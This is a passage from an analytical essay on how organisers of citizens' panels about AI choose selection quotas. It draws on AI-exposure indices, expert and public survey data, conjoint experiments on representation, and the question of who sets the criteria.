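Suppose a job has five equally important tasks. A language model alone could speed up two of them, which count as 1 each. With extra software, it could speed up two more, which count as 0.5 each. It couldn't help with the fifth, which counts as 0. The job's exposure is the average, $(1+1+0.5+0.5+0)/5=0.6$.

These scores predict actual use only moderately well. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares Eloundou and colleagues' scores with Anthropic's index of observed exposure, which is based on how people use its Claude models. Across 756 occupations the correlation was 0.64, and the best of the paper's own measures reached 0.69. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 would put only about 56% of the occupations in the top quarter of one index in the top quarter of the other. An organiser who switched indices would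 therefore count a quite different group of people as highly exposed.

Whether a panel measures exposure to language models or to robots matters even more, because the robotics index correlates negatively with the language-model indices. A quota for people exposed to "AI" could bring in accountants or warehouse staff, depending on which technology the organiser had in mind.

An exposure score also describes the average job in an occupation, not the person who does it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which compares exposure with working conditions, warns that occupational averages hide differences between workplaces and workers. It adds that agreement between indices is weaker evidence when the indices share O\*NET as a source. High exposure needn't mean harm, either. For example, one translator may lose half her clients while another doubles hers.

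An organiser who still wants an exposure quota could write it as follows:

1. Ask volunteers for their job title and main tasks, or those of their last job if they stopped working in the past two years.
2. Match each answer to an official occupation code and look up its score in an index chosen beforehand.
3. Divide the workforce into three equal groups by exposure, using employment statistics.
4. Add a category for people outside paid work.

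If 60% of adults are in work, the quotas for 40 seats with a tolerance of one would be:

| Category | Share of adults | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| High-exposure job | 20% | 7–9 |
| Medium-exposure job | 20% | 7–9 |
| Low-exposure job | 20% | 7–9 |
| Not in paid work | 40% | 15–17 |

A quota on exposed jobs is easier to verify than one on attitudes, because organisers can check a job title against a payslip. British organisers could use the Department for Education's exposure score for UK industries instead of an American index. It rates finance, education and health, among others, as highly exposed. The Tony Blair Institute found that workers in some exposed sectors, such as information and communication, were confident in their AI skills, while those in education and health were much less confident. Programmers could fill all eight places for people in exposed jobs, and they might not anticipate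 what worries a teaching assistant.

### People whom the indices miss

Data workers label examples, rate chatbot replies and remove disturbing material so that companies can train AI systems. Exposure indices measure whether AI could do someone's tasks, but data workers may care more about pay per task or having to read violent text all day. Huang and colleagues list data labellers among the communities that AI developers could involve more closely. Data workers are a tiny part of any national public, and many live in different countries from the product's users, so a proportional national panel will usually have none. If a panel's rules would change their work, for example by requiring more human review of violent conversations, organisers can invite several as witnesses or hold a separate session with them.

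People subject to automated decisions are more numerous but harder to find. The Tony Blair Institute distinguishes active use of AI, which people choose, from passive exposure to systems that decide benefit claims, screen job applicants or monitor staff. A question about chatbot use doesn't identify people who are passively exposed, and views can differ sharply depending on whether AI helps workers or monitors them. In the institute's survey, 40% of British adults were comfortable with AI that personalises training, but only 17% with AI that monitors employees.

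Many volunteers won't know whether an algorithm has ever judged them, so an organiser can instead ask about events, such as whether a lender, landlord, employer or benefits office has turned them down in the past three years. This will include some people whom a human turned down. Official records are more precise where they exist. For example, the Dutch government could in principle invite the thousands of families it wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud, if privacy law allows.

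### Experts

AI experts are the group whose views differ most visibly from the public's. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, surveyed in the second half of 2024. They found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

| View | Experts | Public |
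|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
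| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

Experts and the public disagree most about whether AI will turn out well, and much less about specific risks or who should be in control. The public's general view has barely changed, though the experts' view may have. In June 2026, 52% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

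McClain and colleagues didn't weight the expert answers because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so the figures describe only the experts who replied. Among them, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the US. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Working for a company may make people trust companies more, but people who distrust companies may also prefer to work at universities.

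AI researchers are such a small part of the public that a proportional panel of 40 would have no seats for them. An organiser could still add some for their knowledge. If five experts like those in the survey replaced five typical members, the expected number of people more excited than concerned would rise only from 4.4 to 6.2. The experts could affect the discussion much more, because other members may defer to them on questions of value as well as fact. An expert can explain why a chatbot gives wrong doses, but she doesn't learn from her training how much risk a patient should accept for a quick answer.

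Experts who serve as witnesses can supply the same facts as expert members, but without a vote. Members can question them, hear from a critic, and then deliberate after the witnesses have left. One drawback is that organisers, rather than a lottery, choose the witnesses. Another is that witnesses will have gone home by the third day, when an expert on the panel could still correct a misunderstanding. Organisers can address this second problem by keeping two experts with opposing views on call.

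I think experts should be witnesses by default, and that organisers should choose both women and men, from both universities and companies, because answers differ so much between these groups. A volunteer who works in AI can stay in the general draw, like a doctor on a panel about health. Deliberately adding experts as members makes sense mainly when the panel's task is technical, such as finding faults in a testing procedure.

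### Eight exposed workers or twenty?

Suppose a panel of 40 will discuss whether employers should have to consult staff before giving their tasks to AI. In this invented example, 80% of people in high-exposure jobs support the rule, as do 50% of other workers and 45% of people outside paid work. Using the population shares from the exposure quota above, public support is 54%.

| | Proportional panel | Panel with extra exposed workers |
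|---|---|---|
| High-exposure jobs | 8 seats | 20 seats |
| Other jobs | 16 seats | 10 seats |
| Not in paid work | 16 seats | 10 seats |
| Expected support before deliberation | 54% | 64% |
| Chance of including an experience shared by 10% of exposed workers | 57% | 88% |
| Can claim to speak for | The public, approximately | Nobody as a whole, but it covers exposed workers' concerns better |

The experience in the fifth row might be having to train the AI system that took over one's tasks. A panel with 20 exposed workers will probably include someone who has done this and can explain what consultation would have changed, while a panel with eight has close to an even chance of including such a person.

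The second panel's vote overstates public support by ten percentage points. Its organisers could report that a panel weighted towards exposed workers found the draft rule too weak, and list the panel's reasons, but they could not report that most citizens agree. Even as an estimate of exposed workers' views, a sample of 20 has a margin of error of about 22 points.

### Panels drawn only from an affected group

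An organiser can go further and give every seat to people in the affected group. Members then don't have to persuade anyone that their problem exists, so they can spend the time on their disagreements about it. Those who depend on an employer or a benefits office may also speak more freely when nobody representing it is in the room. The all-affected principle supports such a panel when the decision affects hardly anyone else.

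Researchers have used this approach to test AI systems. In a community-centred evaluation cited by Huang and colleagues, Qadri and colleagues (2023) asked people from South Asia how well image generators depicted their cultures. A nationally representative American panel would have suited this task poorly, because few of its members could have spotted a wrong detail in a picture of a Bangladeshi street. But the South Asian participants were only assessing a product's faults and did not have to decide policy.

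Panels that give affected people a say over policy are less developed. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies on AI and says that decisions should be "informed by everyone who they affect". In September 2026 it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for these assemblies. Stanford's deliberation on Colorado's AI law included a separate sample of state residents, but this is only a partial precedent.

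Most decisions affect more than one group. People wrongly accused by a fraud-detection algorithm know its failures best, but other claimants may wait longer for payment if officials check every case by hand, and taxpayers bear the cost of undetected fraud. A panel of the wrongly accused can say what went wrong and which safeguards would have helped them. If it also decides how much to spend on those safeguards, it excludes other claimants and taxpayers, whom the all-affected principle would include. As with a panel that gives a minority extra seats, its members could write proposals and leave the decision to a proportional group, which would have to answer each proposal in writing.

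## Survey experiments on which attributes the public cares about

Organisers balance a panel partly so that people who aren't on it will accept its recommendations. Researchers have therefore begun to ask those people about its make-up. Some ask participants what sort of person they would want to represent them, while others describe a whole panel and ask whether its decisions would be fair. None of the experiments below concerns AI, and most are about climate, so their results only suggest what people might want from an AI panel.

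### How a conjoint experiment works

When asked directly which attributes matter, people can say that all of them do. A conjoint experiment makes them trade one attribute against another by having them choose between invented people whose attributes vary at random. A respondent might see a Green supporter over 60 from Wales beside a Conservative under 30 from London, and pick the one she thinks would better represent her in a citizens' assembly.

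Because the computer draws each attribute separately, candidates who share a respondent's party are no more likely than others to share the respondent's age or region. If respondents choose those candidates more often, the shared party must be the reason.

Kalayci and colleagues ran two such surveys in the UK through Prolific. In the first, 1,151 people judged five pairs of candidates for a general assembly and five pairs for a climate assembly. The general assembly profiles included the candidate's party, which the climate assembly profiles replaced with concern about climate change. In the second, 576 people judged ten pairs for a climate assembly, and the profiles included both attributes. Every profile in both surveys also listed gender, age, region, type of area, ethnicity, disability and education.

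For most attributes, each candidate had a 50% chance of matching the respondent, so supporters of small parties saw as many matches as supporters of large ones. The effect of attribute $a$ is

$$\hat\tau_a=\frac{1}{N_a}\sum_i\left(\bar Y_{i,\text{different}}-\bar Y_{i,\text{same}}\right),$$

where $\bar Y_{i,\text{same}}$ is the share of matching candidates that respondent $i$ chose, $\bar Y_{i,\text{different}}$ is the same share for candidates who didn't match, and $N_a$ is the number of respondents who saw both kinds. Someone who chose four of the five candidates from her own party and one of the five from other parties would have an effect of −60 percentage points for party.

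### Party, climate concern and everything else

The paper plots the average effects on a chart, so the figures below are estimates calculated from two tables in its supplement, one giving each attribute's relative importance and the other the age and gender effects. The estimates could be off by a point.

| Attribute on which the candidate differs | General assembly | Climate assembly, party hidden | Climate assembly, both shown |
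|---|---|---|---|
| Party | −34 | not shown | −20 |
| Climate concern | not shown | −32 | −16 |
| Region | −13 | −13 | −9 |
| Age | −13 | −11 | −8 |
| Education | −10 | −8 | −8 |
| Gender | −9 | −7 | −3 |
| Ethnicity | −8 | −7 | −6 |
| Type of area | −4 | −6 | −1 |
| Disability | −2 | −2 | −2 |

An effect of −34 means respondents chose roughly two thirds of the candidates from their own party and one third of the others. Party and climate concern had much larger effects than any demographic attribute. Age and region had the next largest effects.

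Party's lead over climate concern in the last column is less certain than it looks. In the first survey, when a candidate's level of concern differed from the respondent's, the other three levels were equally likely. In the second, combinations of party and concern appeared roughly as often as they do among real people. If a "very concerned" Labour supporter saw another Labour supporter with a different level of concern, that candidate was "fairly concerned" about 80% of the time. Respondents barely penalised candidates whose concern was this close to their own, so showing more of them reduced the average effect of concern.

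The question's wording also matters, because respondents had to judge who would "better represent you, as someone who shares a similar background, experiences, and concerns". This directed respondents to look for similarity, and the word "concerns" may have drawn their attention to climate concern. A respondent who wanted a representative with more patience or knowledge than herself could not say so.

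The effects also differed between groups of respondents. For a general assembly, candidates from a different age group from the respondent's lost 21 points among people aged 16–29, but only 10 to 12 points among older respondents. For candidates of a different gender, the loss was 12 points among women and 5 among men. Kalayci and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory, but the same two patterns appeared in all three tasks. They suggest that an attribute can have a modest average effect even if it matters a good deal to the people who are most often outnumbered.

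### Can a single distance predict the choices?

Ebadian and Micha's selection method gives large groups of similar people a panel member who is close to them. It needs a measure of distance between people and takes the weights in that measure as given. Researchers could use conjoint choices to estimate those weights and to check whether people judge representatives by distance at all.

Kalayci and colleagues defined the distance between respondent $p$ and candidate $c$ as

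$$d(p,c)=\sum_h w_h\,\delta_h(p_h,c_h).$$

For most attributes, $\delta_h$ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For age, education and climate concern, it grows with the gap, so "very concerned" is one third of a unit from "fairly concerned" and one unit from "not at all concerned". The researchers chose the weights $w_h$ that best explained the choices of 85% of the respondents, then used those weights to predict that the other 15% would pick whichever candidate was closer.

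In the climate task without party, the weights (scaled to add up to 1) included 0.46 for climate concern, 0.14 for age and 0.05 for gender. If a respondent is a very concerned woman under 30, a woman who is "not very concerned" but otherwise like her is at a distance of $0.46\times\frac23=0.31$. A very concerned man over 60 who is otherwise like her is at $0.14+0.05=0.19$, so the model predicts that she'll choose him. If the other woman were "fairly concerned", her distance would be 0.15, and the model would predict that the respondent chooses her.

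| Method of prediction | General assembly | Climate assembly, party hidden | Climate assembly, both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Counting matches, all attributes equal | 67% | 65% | 64% |
| Weighted distance | 73% | 76% | 69% |
| Model in which weights vary with the respondent | 74% | 78% | 71% |

The weighted distance used only eight or nine coefficients but predicted choices nearly as well as a model with over 200. It is a reasonable summary of how people choose, and better than treating all attributes alike, but it still got between a quarter and a third of the choices wrong.

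Some of those errors arise because distance has to be the same in both directions. Very concerned respondents strongly preferred candidates at their own level to less concerned ones, but fairly concerned respondents had no comparable preference for their own level over candidates who were *more* concerned. They apparently didn't mind a representative who worried more than they did. Similarly, on an AI panel, a mildly worried person might accept a very worried representative but not an enthusiast, and no set of weights could capture that.

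The distance model also qualifies the finding that party matters most. In the second survey, a different party added 0.19 to the distance, more than a one-step difference in climate concern (0.11) but less than a two-step difference (0.23). Party and concern also provided separate information. Demographics alone predicted 60% of choices, adding party raised this to about 66%, and adding concern as well raised it to 69%. This fits the paper's resampling test, in which party quotas did little to balance panels on climate concern.

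### What the profiles left out

A conjoint experiment can only measure attributes that researchers thought to include, so the second survey ended by asking people which other attributes would help show how well someone represents them. Of the 576 respondents, 261 wrote something, and 179 named at least one new theme.

People most often suggested qualities such as listening, openness and honesty (27 people), followed by socioeconomic position (22) and occupation or work experience (20). Family or household situation, local connections, and general ability or education had 19 mentions each, and 17 people mentioned knowledge of climate change or respect for evidence.

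The 27 people are only about 5% of the sample, and they may have been especially likely to notice that character was missing because they had just judged ten pairs of profiles that didn't mention it. But their answers show that some people want qualities that quotas can't deliver. A quota for good listeners wouldn't work, because nearly every applicant would claim to be one and no census records how many there are. Organisers can do more to improve listening with good facilitators than with the selection form.

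A few respondents rejected the exercise. One cared only about sharing views with a representative, not background, and thought that matching people on background led to stereotyping. Another didn't need a personal representative of the same ethnicity, gender or disability status, but did want people from those groups in the assembly. This respondent gave different answers about who should represent them personally and who should be in the assembly, and most of the disagreement between these experiments comes from the difference between those two questions.

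### Experiments on whole panels

In late 2022, 1,308 Irish adults read about an invented decision on whether to introduce a universal basic income of €200 a week. Some read that parliament had decided alone, and others that it had first consulted a randomly selected panel. The panel either closely mirrored the public or had five or 20 percentage points too many graduates or people who disagreed with the respondent about basic income, which made four biased versions. Parliament and the panel always took the side the respondent opposed, because a fair process has to win the acceptance of those who dislike the outcome.

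A panel that mirrored the public raised ratings of the process's fairness and the decision's acceptability by about 60% of a standard deviation each. A five-point excess of graduates removed nearly half the gain in perceived fairness, and a five-point excess of opponents removed about half. With a 20-point excess of opponents, people rated the process no fairer than if parliament had decided alone. A 20-point excess of graduates wasn't significantly worse than a five-point one.

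This experiment is good evidence for balancing on opinion, but the comparison with education isn't quite even. The opinion bias always went against the respondent, who could reasonably suspect that it had decided the outcome, while extra graduates didn't obviously favour either side. The experiment also didn't test how people react to a bias in their own favour.

The five-point result is a problem for organisers of small panels because chance alone often produces a deviation that large. On a panel of 40, five points is two seats, and a plain random draw from an evenly divided public is off by at least that much about 64% of the time. Respondents penalised the deviation only after reading the exact figures, which a newspaper might not print.

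A second experiment used true facts about a real panel. In 2022 Luxembourg held a national climate assembly with 60 members. While it was meeting, 2,250 residents read a short description of it. Six groups then learned one fact about its members, and a seventh learned nothing more:

- 40% had a master's degree, against 30% of the population.
- 36% had at most finished secondary school, against 46%.
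- 53% were Luxembourg nationals with no other citizenship, exactly as in the population.
- 43% found politics very interesting, against 24%.
- 80% were satisfied with the government, against 60%.
- 77% put the environment before jobs and economic opportunities, whereas 51% of the population put the economy first.

Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to accept the recommendations of an assembly like this one. None of the six facts made a significant difference. The average was 6.2 among people who got no extra information, and the highest average in any group was 6.3, among people who read about the accurate share of nationals.

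The Luxembourg groups were large enough to reveal an effect like the Irish one. With about 320 people in each, a difference of about 15% of a standard deviation would have been significant, and the smaller biases in Ireland had a negative effect roughly twice that size. The choice of comparison is a likelier explanation. In Ireland, respondents who read about a biased panel were compared with others who read about a perfect one, whereas the comparison group in Luxembourg saw no figures and may not have assumed that the assembly was perfect. The bias also favoured some Luxembourg respondents. Someone who puts the environment first might be pleased that most members agree with her, which would offset someone else's annoyance in the average.

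Among people who had earlier been unwilling or undecided about accepting such an assembly's recommendations, willingness rose from 5.9 to 6.4 when they learned that the share of nationals was right. People who had been willing became less willing when they learned that it had too few less-educated members, too many government supporters or too many people who put the environment first. These are four significant results in 12 tests (six facts, each tested in two groups), and chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. But their p-values were between 0.02 and 0.04, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for 12 tests. Composition probably matters to some people, but these results are weak evidence about which facts matter to whom.

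*Climate change assemblies as spaces for the potential mitigation of climate policy misperceptions* (Suiter, Saude and McNally, 2025) describes an experiment in five European countries that tested whether information about an assembly's procedures can reduce misperceptions about climate policy. It reports that reading about an assembly made little difference for most people.

### Reserving seats for those most affected

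The Irish result suggests that people want a panel to mirror the public, but *Is sortition the ideal?* (2026, *Political Psychology*) found that they can prefer one that deliberately doesn't. Its two British experiments compared climate assemblies drawn purely at random with assemblies that also recruit from the groups the policy affects most. The targeted assemblies received more support, although the researchers had expected random selection to seem fairer.

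About 3,000 people took part, according to Loughborough University's *People are more likely to trust climate assemblies*. In the targeted version, the organisers chose half the members at random and reserved the other half for people such as the young or workers in the energy industry. Neither account gives the size of the effect, so it's unclear how strong the preference was.

Reserving half the seats distorts a panel far more than a few extra graduates do. The two findings can both be true if people object to a bias that looks like a failure but accept one that has a good reason. Irish respondents read that the panel had missed its target, while British respondents read that the organisers had given seats to the people with the most at stake. A direct test would describe the same panel to everyone, such as one with 20 energy workers among 40 members, and tell half the respondents that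 this mix was deliberate and the other half that too few other people had volunteered.

The British experiments also compared reserved seats with purely random selection, which is rare in practice. They don't show whether people prefer reserved seats to the usual alternative, a panel with proportional quotas. They don't show which affected groups the public would favour either, because respondents who read about "young people or workers in the energy industry" may have pictured whichever group they liked better.

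The result gives some support to AI panels with extra seats for workers exposed to AI or people harmed by automated decisions, provided that organisers explain the seats openly. But such a panel's vote can't substitute for the public's.

### Feeling represented and accepting a decision

The conjoint and whole-panel experiments produced different results on education. In the conjoint tasks, people preferred a representative with their own level of education. In the whole-panel experiment in Ireland, graduates objected to a surplus of graduates about as much as everyone else did. In the one in Luxembourg, respondents with more education were almost a point less willing to accept the assembly's recommendations after learning that it had too few less-educated members.

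A graduate can consistently want another graduate to speak for her and think it unfair if graduates take half the seats, because the first preference concerns one seat and the second concerns how all the seats are shared out. The two are related, since Kalayci and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw members as "people like me" found assemblies more legitimate. But a panel can satisfy either preference without the other. It could include someone from every party and still have far too many Greens, or match the party proportions exactly but have nobody whom a lonely, unemployed 19-year-old would see as like him.

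The conjoint results come closer to showing whose complete absence people would notice, but organisers can't use them to work out how many seats a group should have. The Irish results are about proportions, but they cover only two attributes.

In *Representativeness of Deliberative Mini-Publics and Perceived Legitimacy*, Sipma and Jacobs describe an experiment they designed around the Dutch climate assembly, which matched the population on gender, education, region, age and opinion on climate change. They vary whether people learn about the assembly's demographic balance or its balance of opinion, then ask separately whether people feel represented by it and whether they consider it fair. Their conference abstract doesn't include results.

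### From a preference to a quota

Suppose an AI developer ran a conjoint experiment and found that people care most about whether a representative shares their view of AI. Setting quotas on the five attributes with the largest effects would be a mistake for several reasons.

A party quota may add little if a respondent only wants one member from her own party, because a random draw usually supplies one. Reform UK supporters were 15% of the first survey's respondents, and a random draw of 40 respondents would leave them out less than once in 500 draws. SNP supporters were 2.5%, and about 36% of draws would leave them out, but a quota with a tolerance of one seat wouldn't guarantee such a small group a member either. Self-selection and people's wish for fair proportions are therefore stronger reasons for party quotas than the large effect of party in the conjoint experiment.

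Average effects also count everyone equally, so they can understate what matters to a minority. If 5% of people cared enough about an attribute to produce a 40-point effect among them, and nobody else cared, the average would be two points, the same as the estimate for disability. Disabled people may still care whether the panel includes anyone disabled, and an organiser who dropped disability because of that average could exclude the people with most to contribute on, say, voice assistants.

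The problem is worse for ethnicity. About 86% of the first survey's respondents were White, so White people made most of the choices between White and non-White candidates that produced the eight-point effect. White people's preference for White representatives is not an argument for an ethnicity quota. The good arguments for one are about experience and past exclusion, and they would hold even if the effect were zero. Kalayci and colleagues warn that selecting for similarity alone could reproduce people's tendency to favour their own group, and they recommend keeping explicit safeguards for inclusion.

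The public's wish to have a panel stratified by an attribute is not evidence that the attribute affects the panel's recommendations. Party may matter to the public as a sign of whose side someone is on, even for AI questions on which the parties agree. A party quota could then make the panel more acceptable to the public without changing what it decides. That can be reason enough for the quota, but only if people find out about it. In Luxembourg, about 70% of respondents had heard of the climate assembly, yet on average they answered only one of three factual questions about it correctly.

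A large effect is a reason to shortlist an attribute, but the organisers still have to check that they can measure it, find a target for it and recruit enough volunteers. For panels on AI, the shortlist itself is a guess until someone surveys the public. A survey like the first British one, which nearly everyone finished in under 18 minutes, could show respondents profiles that vary by party, concern about AI, chatbot use and exposure to automation at work. It could then describe a complete panel on AI to the same respondents, with some of those attributes balanced and others not, to test whether the attributes people want in their own representative also make them accept a decision they dislike.

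## Who chooses the attributes

The public rarely has a say in a panel's stratification variables. A few people usually choose them early, and most of those people work for the organisation that pays for the panel or the one that runs the lottery. The best-documented cases are citizens' assemblies on other subjects, and AI developers make the same choice with less outside supervision than those assemblies have.

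### Who decides in practice

*Before the assembly*, a guide from DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, describes how the work is usually divided. A commissioner, such as a city council, pays for the assembly and hires a specialist operator to run it. Staff from both form a project team. The operator usually selects the members, and the project team oversees the selection. Some assemblies also have an oversight group, which may come from a university and can include representatives of political parties.

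DemocracyNext follows the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments. One principle is that a team independent of the commissioner should have the final say on how the process runs. But the commissioner still chooses the operator, so an operator that insists on a party quota the commissioner dislikes could lose the next contract.

The choice also comes before most people know the panel exists. In a 2020 report for the OECD, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė list four things organisers decide before sending invitations: the population, the number of seats, the stratification variables and the invitation method.

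Census officials who have never heard of the panel help shape its list of attributes when organisers copy census categories. The category "white other", for example, covers both a Polish warehouse worker and an American banker. A recruitment firm's database can also limit which attributes organisers use, as when Collective Constitutional AI left out race.

The operator's habits also affect the choice of attributes. Gill and Lord, in *Diversity, inclusion and intersectionality*, examined recruitment by the Sortition Foundation from the inside. The foundation had used two measures of socioeconomic status interchangeably: a person's education and the Index of Multiple Deprivation, a government score from 1 to 10 for the area where they live.

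For a 2021 assembly on British democracy, the foundation wrote to 20,000 addresses and 344 people registered. It sent a fifth of the letters only to the most deprived 30% of areas, and the pool of volunteers was close to the public on deprivation. But roughly 60% of the pool was highly educated, compared with 27% of the population. Volunteers from deprived areas were almost as highly educated as the rest, so a quota on deprivation would have done little to bring in people with less education.

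Gill and Lord call their analysis informal. They compared a 2021 pool from the whole UK with the 2011 census for England and Wales, because only that census gave them data on education by ethnic group. The population became more educated between those years, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

### What the guidance says

The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* call for a panel that is "a microcosm of the general public". This leaves open which of the public's characteristics the panel should match. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that organisers always used demographics, usually at least gender, age, geography and a measure of income or education. DemocracyNext warns against adding too many variables.

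Involve's *Representative*, which makes only demographic balance essential, also advises organisers to think about the scrutiny that their recruitment method will face.

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė accept that a panel on a controversial subject may need attitude quotas to be credible. But organisers who "correct the balance" can look as though they are steering the panel towards a result they already want. When in doubt, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė lean towards minimal intervention.

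A short list of attributes can also look bad. If an AI company balances only on demographics and most members are enthusiastic users of its chatbot, critics will suspect that the company wanted that outcome.

Organisers of panels on the same subject have chosen different attributes. The French climate convention of 2019–20 balanced its members only on demographics, while Climate Assembly UK also balanced on concern about climate change. Toronto's 2019 Climate Action Panel instead asked volunteers whether they agreed that everyone, including themselves, needed to reduce their emissions.

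Yarra Valley Water, an Australian utility, is a closer parallel for companies. In 2017 it asked 35 customers to advise on its five-year plan, and it stratified the panel by gender, age, geography and whether people owned or rented their home. Tenancy is relevant because owners and renters may pay for water differently. An AI developer could similarly distinguish people who pay for its chatbot from those who use the free version, although neither group includes non-users.

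This guidance is more helpful on which attributes are usually included than on how to settle a disagreement about them. DemocracyNext does suggest holding a stakeholder workshop or an open call for comments before organisers finalise the design.

### A list that a parliament adopted

The German parliament, the Bundestag, went further than most commissioners with its 2023 assembly on food. It set the criteria in its 10 May decision to create the assembly. The Bundestag's *So funktioniert die Auslosung* (2023), published on 30 May, explained the whole selection method, with a section on each criterion. Invitations went out in mid-June, and the final draw took place on 21 July.

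According to *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected*, the selection criteria were state, municipality size, gender, age, education and attitude to vegan or vegetarian food. An algorithm used the pool of 2,220 volunteers to put together 1,000 possible panels that met these criteria. A public lottery then picked one panel of 160 people.

This timetable meant nobody could adjust the list after seeing who had volunteered. A parliament also answers to voters, and a member who objected to the diet question could say so in public. However, a parliamentary majority can outvote the opposition on a list of criteria.

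Officials also had some influence before the vote. On 25 April, two weeks before the Bundestag adopted the criteria, its administration drew the municipalities where the invitations would go. That draw already used quotas for two of the six criteria, state and municipality size, though officials were presumably working from a draft.

To show that this draw was fair, the organisers decided at about 2 pm to hold it at 4 pm, using numbers that a public generator, which issues new random data every minute, would produce then. They therefore could not have known the result in advance or repeated the draw until they liked the outcome. No similar procedure can show that a list of attributes is fair, because choosing the list requires judgement.

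The Bundestag's *Bericht zu den Ergebnissen des Losverfahrens* (2023) documents and justifies every departure from the announced method, such as drawing new municipalities when a registration office missed its deadline. In a later account, the Bundestag described the panel as mirroring the population on age, gender, education, municipality size and state, but did not mention diet. It would have been better to report the target and the result for all six criteria, because diet was probably the one critics most wanted to check.

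### Who chose for AI exercises

The developer or its research partner appears to have chosen the variables in the AI exercises discussed earlier. None of the published accounts mentions an outside body that had to approve the list, even for the forums where outsiders checked the briefing materials.

Accountability, where it existed, came mostly from publication. Readers can criticise the omission of race from Collective Constitutional AI because the researchers reported it, but they can't criticise the choices of forums whose summaries don't list any variables.

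A developer has an interest in the panel's result. It might prefer a panel without people who refuse to use its products, and it could get one by leaving AI use off the list of attributes and recruiting online. There is no evidence that any developer has done this deliberately, but an accidental omission would produce the same panel.

### Two lists and two majorities

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose 400 people volunteer for a 40-seat panel that will vote on whether a chatbot may give medical advice without telling the user to see a doctor. The organisers agree to balance the panel by gender, age and socioeconomic status, but disagree about how to measure the last.

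- **List A** uses the area where people live. Half the public lives in more deprived areas, so half the seats go to people from there.
- **List B** uses education. 30% of the public has a degree, so 12 seats go to graduates and 28 to non-graduates.

Both lists are defensible. As in the pool that Gill and Lord studied, 60% of the volunteers are graduates, and the share is the same in deprived areas as elsewhere.

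| | Volunteers | In favour | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 240 | 156 | 65% |
| Non-graduates | 160 | 56 | 35% |

Suppose also that gender, age and area make no difference to people's views once we know their education. List A doesn't restrict education, so its panels have 24 graduates on average. The expected number of members in favour is

$$24\times0.65+16\times0.35=21.2.$$

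With list B, it is

$$12\times0.65+28\times0.35=17.6.$$

The result varies by chance from draw to draw. About 59% of the panels drawn with list A would have a majority in favour, compared with about 15% of those drawn with list B, even though the volunteers, their opinions and the lottery are the same.

If volunteers are typical of people with the same education, 44% of the public is in favour and list B gives the more accurate panel. But the organisers usually don't know this. Each panel meets its own quotas, so both would pass the standard checks.

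The effect of changing the list depends on how much the groups differ in their opinions. Panels drawn using the two lists differ by 30 percentage points in their share of graduates, and graduates differ from non-graduates by 30 points in their support, so support on the two panels differs by $0.3\times0.3$, or 9 points. If graduates and non-graduates differed by only 10 points, the panels would differ by 3 points, which would matter only in a close vote. Demographic gaps in opinions about AI are often small, so most changes to a list won't reverse a decision.

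An organiser has much more power if the list of variables is still open when registration closes. Five optional variables give 32 possible lists. If volunteers also give their views on AI when they register, the organiser can simulate panels under all 32 and pick the most convenient list. Any of these lists might sound reasonable to an outsider.

### The regress problem

Spada and Peixoto want organisers to justify their sampling as a political decision. In the same exchange, Redman says the right degree of intersectional representation depends on "the relevant political community's criteria for legitimacy" (Redman and colleagues). But someone has to speak for that community. If a committee chooses the attributes, someone has to choose the committee, and that person has to be chosen too.

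Democracies usually end this regress at an elected body. Germans who dislike the food assembly's criteria can vote for another party. No elected body represents the users of a chatbot in a hundred countries, so its developer can't end the regress this way. The developer can still make bad choices easier to notice and correct, and make it harder for a single interest to quietly take control of the process. The following proposals do this to different degrees.

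The easiest safeguard is to publish the list of attributes, and the reasons for it, before registration opens. This prevents organisers from fitting the list to the people who register, and it gives critics time to object. It doesn't resolve the regress over who should choose the attributes, because the same people still choose them. It also doesn't stop a developer from choosing a biased list at the start, although the developer would have to defend it in public.

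Publishing the list of attributes makes it easier for volunteers to guess which answers will improve their chances of selection. Organisers could avoid this by depositing the list with a notary and releasing it after registration closes but before the draw. Critics could not then comment early, so this method suits panels where organisers are seriously worried about volunteers lying.

An independent or multi-party committee takes the decision away from the developer's staff, but choosing who appoints the committee raises the same problem. A developer can pick sympathetic academics, while political parties may look after party balance and forget people who don't vote. A better arrangement for AI might let groups with opposing interests, such as a trade union, a consumer organisation and the developer, each name one member. Someone still has to decide which groups get a nominee, but a committee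 chosen this way is harder for one interest to control than one picked entirely by the developer.

Another option is to ask the public which attributes matter, as the survey experiments do. Someone still has to decide which attributes to balance the survey's sample on, but this is less of a problem than for a panel, since a survey can have thousands of respondents and analysts can reweight the answers in several ways to see whether the ranking changes. Capture is easier through the questionnaire than through the sample, because if the list of options leaves out an attribute such as AI use, respondents can't choose it. Average answers can also hide what matters to a minority, so the result works better as advice than as a rule.

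A developer could instead let each panel set the criteria for the next, since its members have seen which experiences were missing from the discussion. Somebody else has to choose the first panel, but their mistakes matter less if later panels correct them. Suppose the first panel has 20 percentage points too many graduates. If each panel's criteria remove half of the remaining imbalance, the excess falls to 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. But the excess stays at 20 points if members see nothing wrong with the panel they served on, and it grows if they prefer people like themselves.

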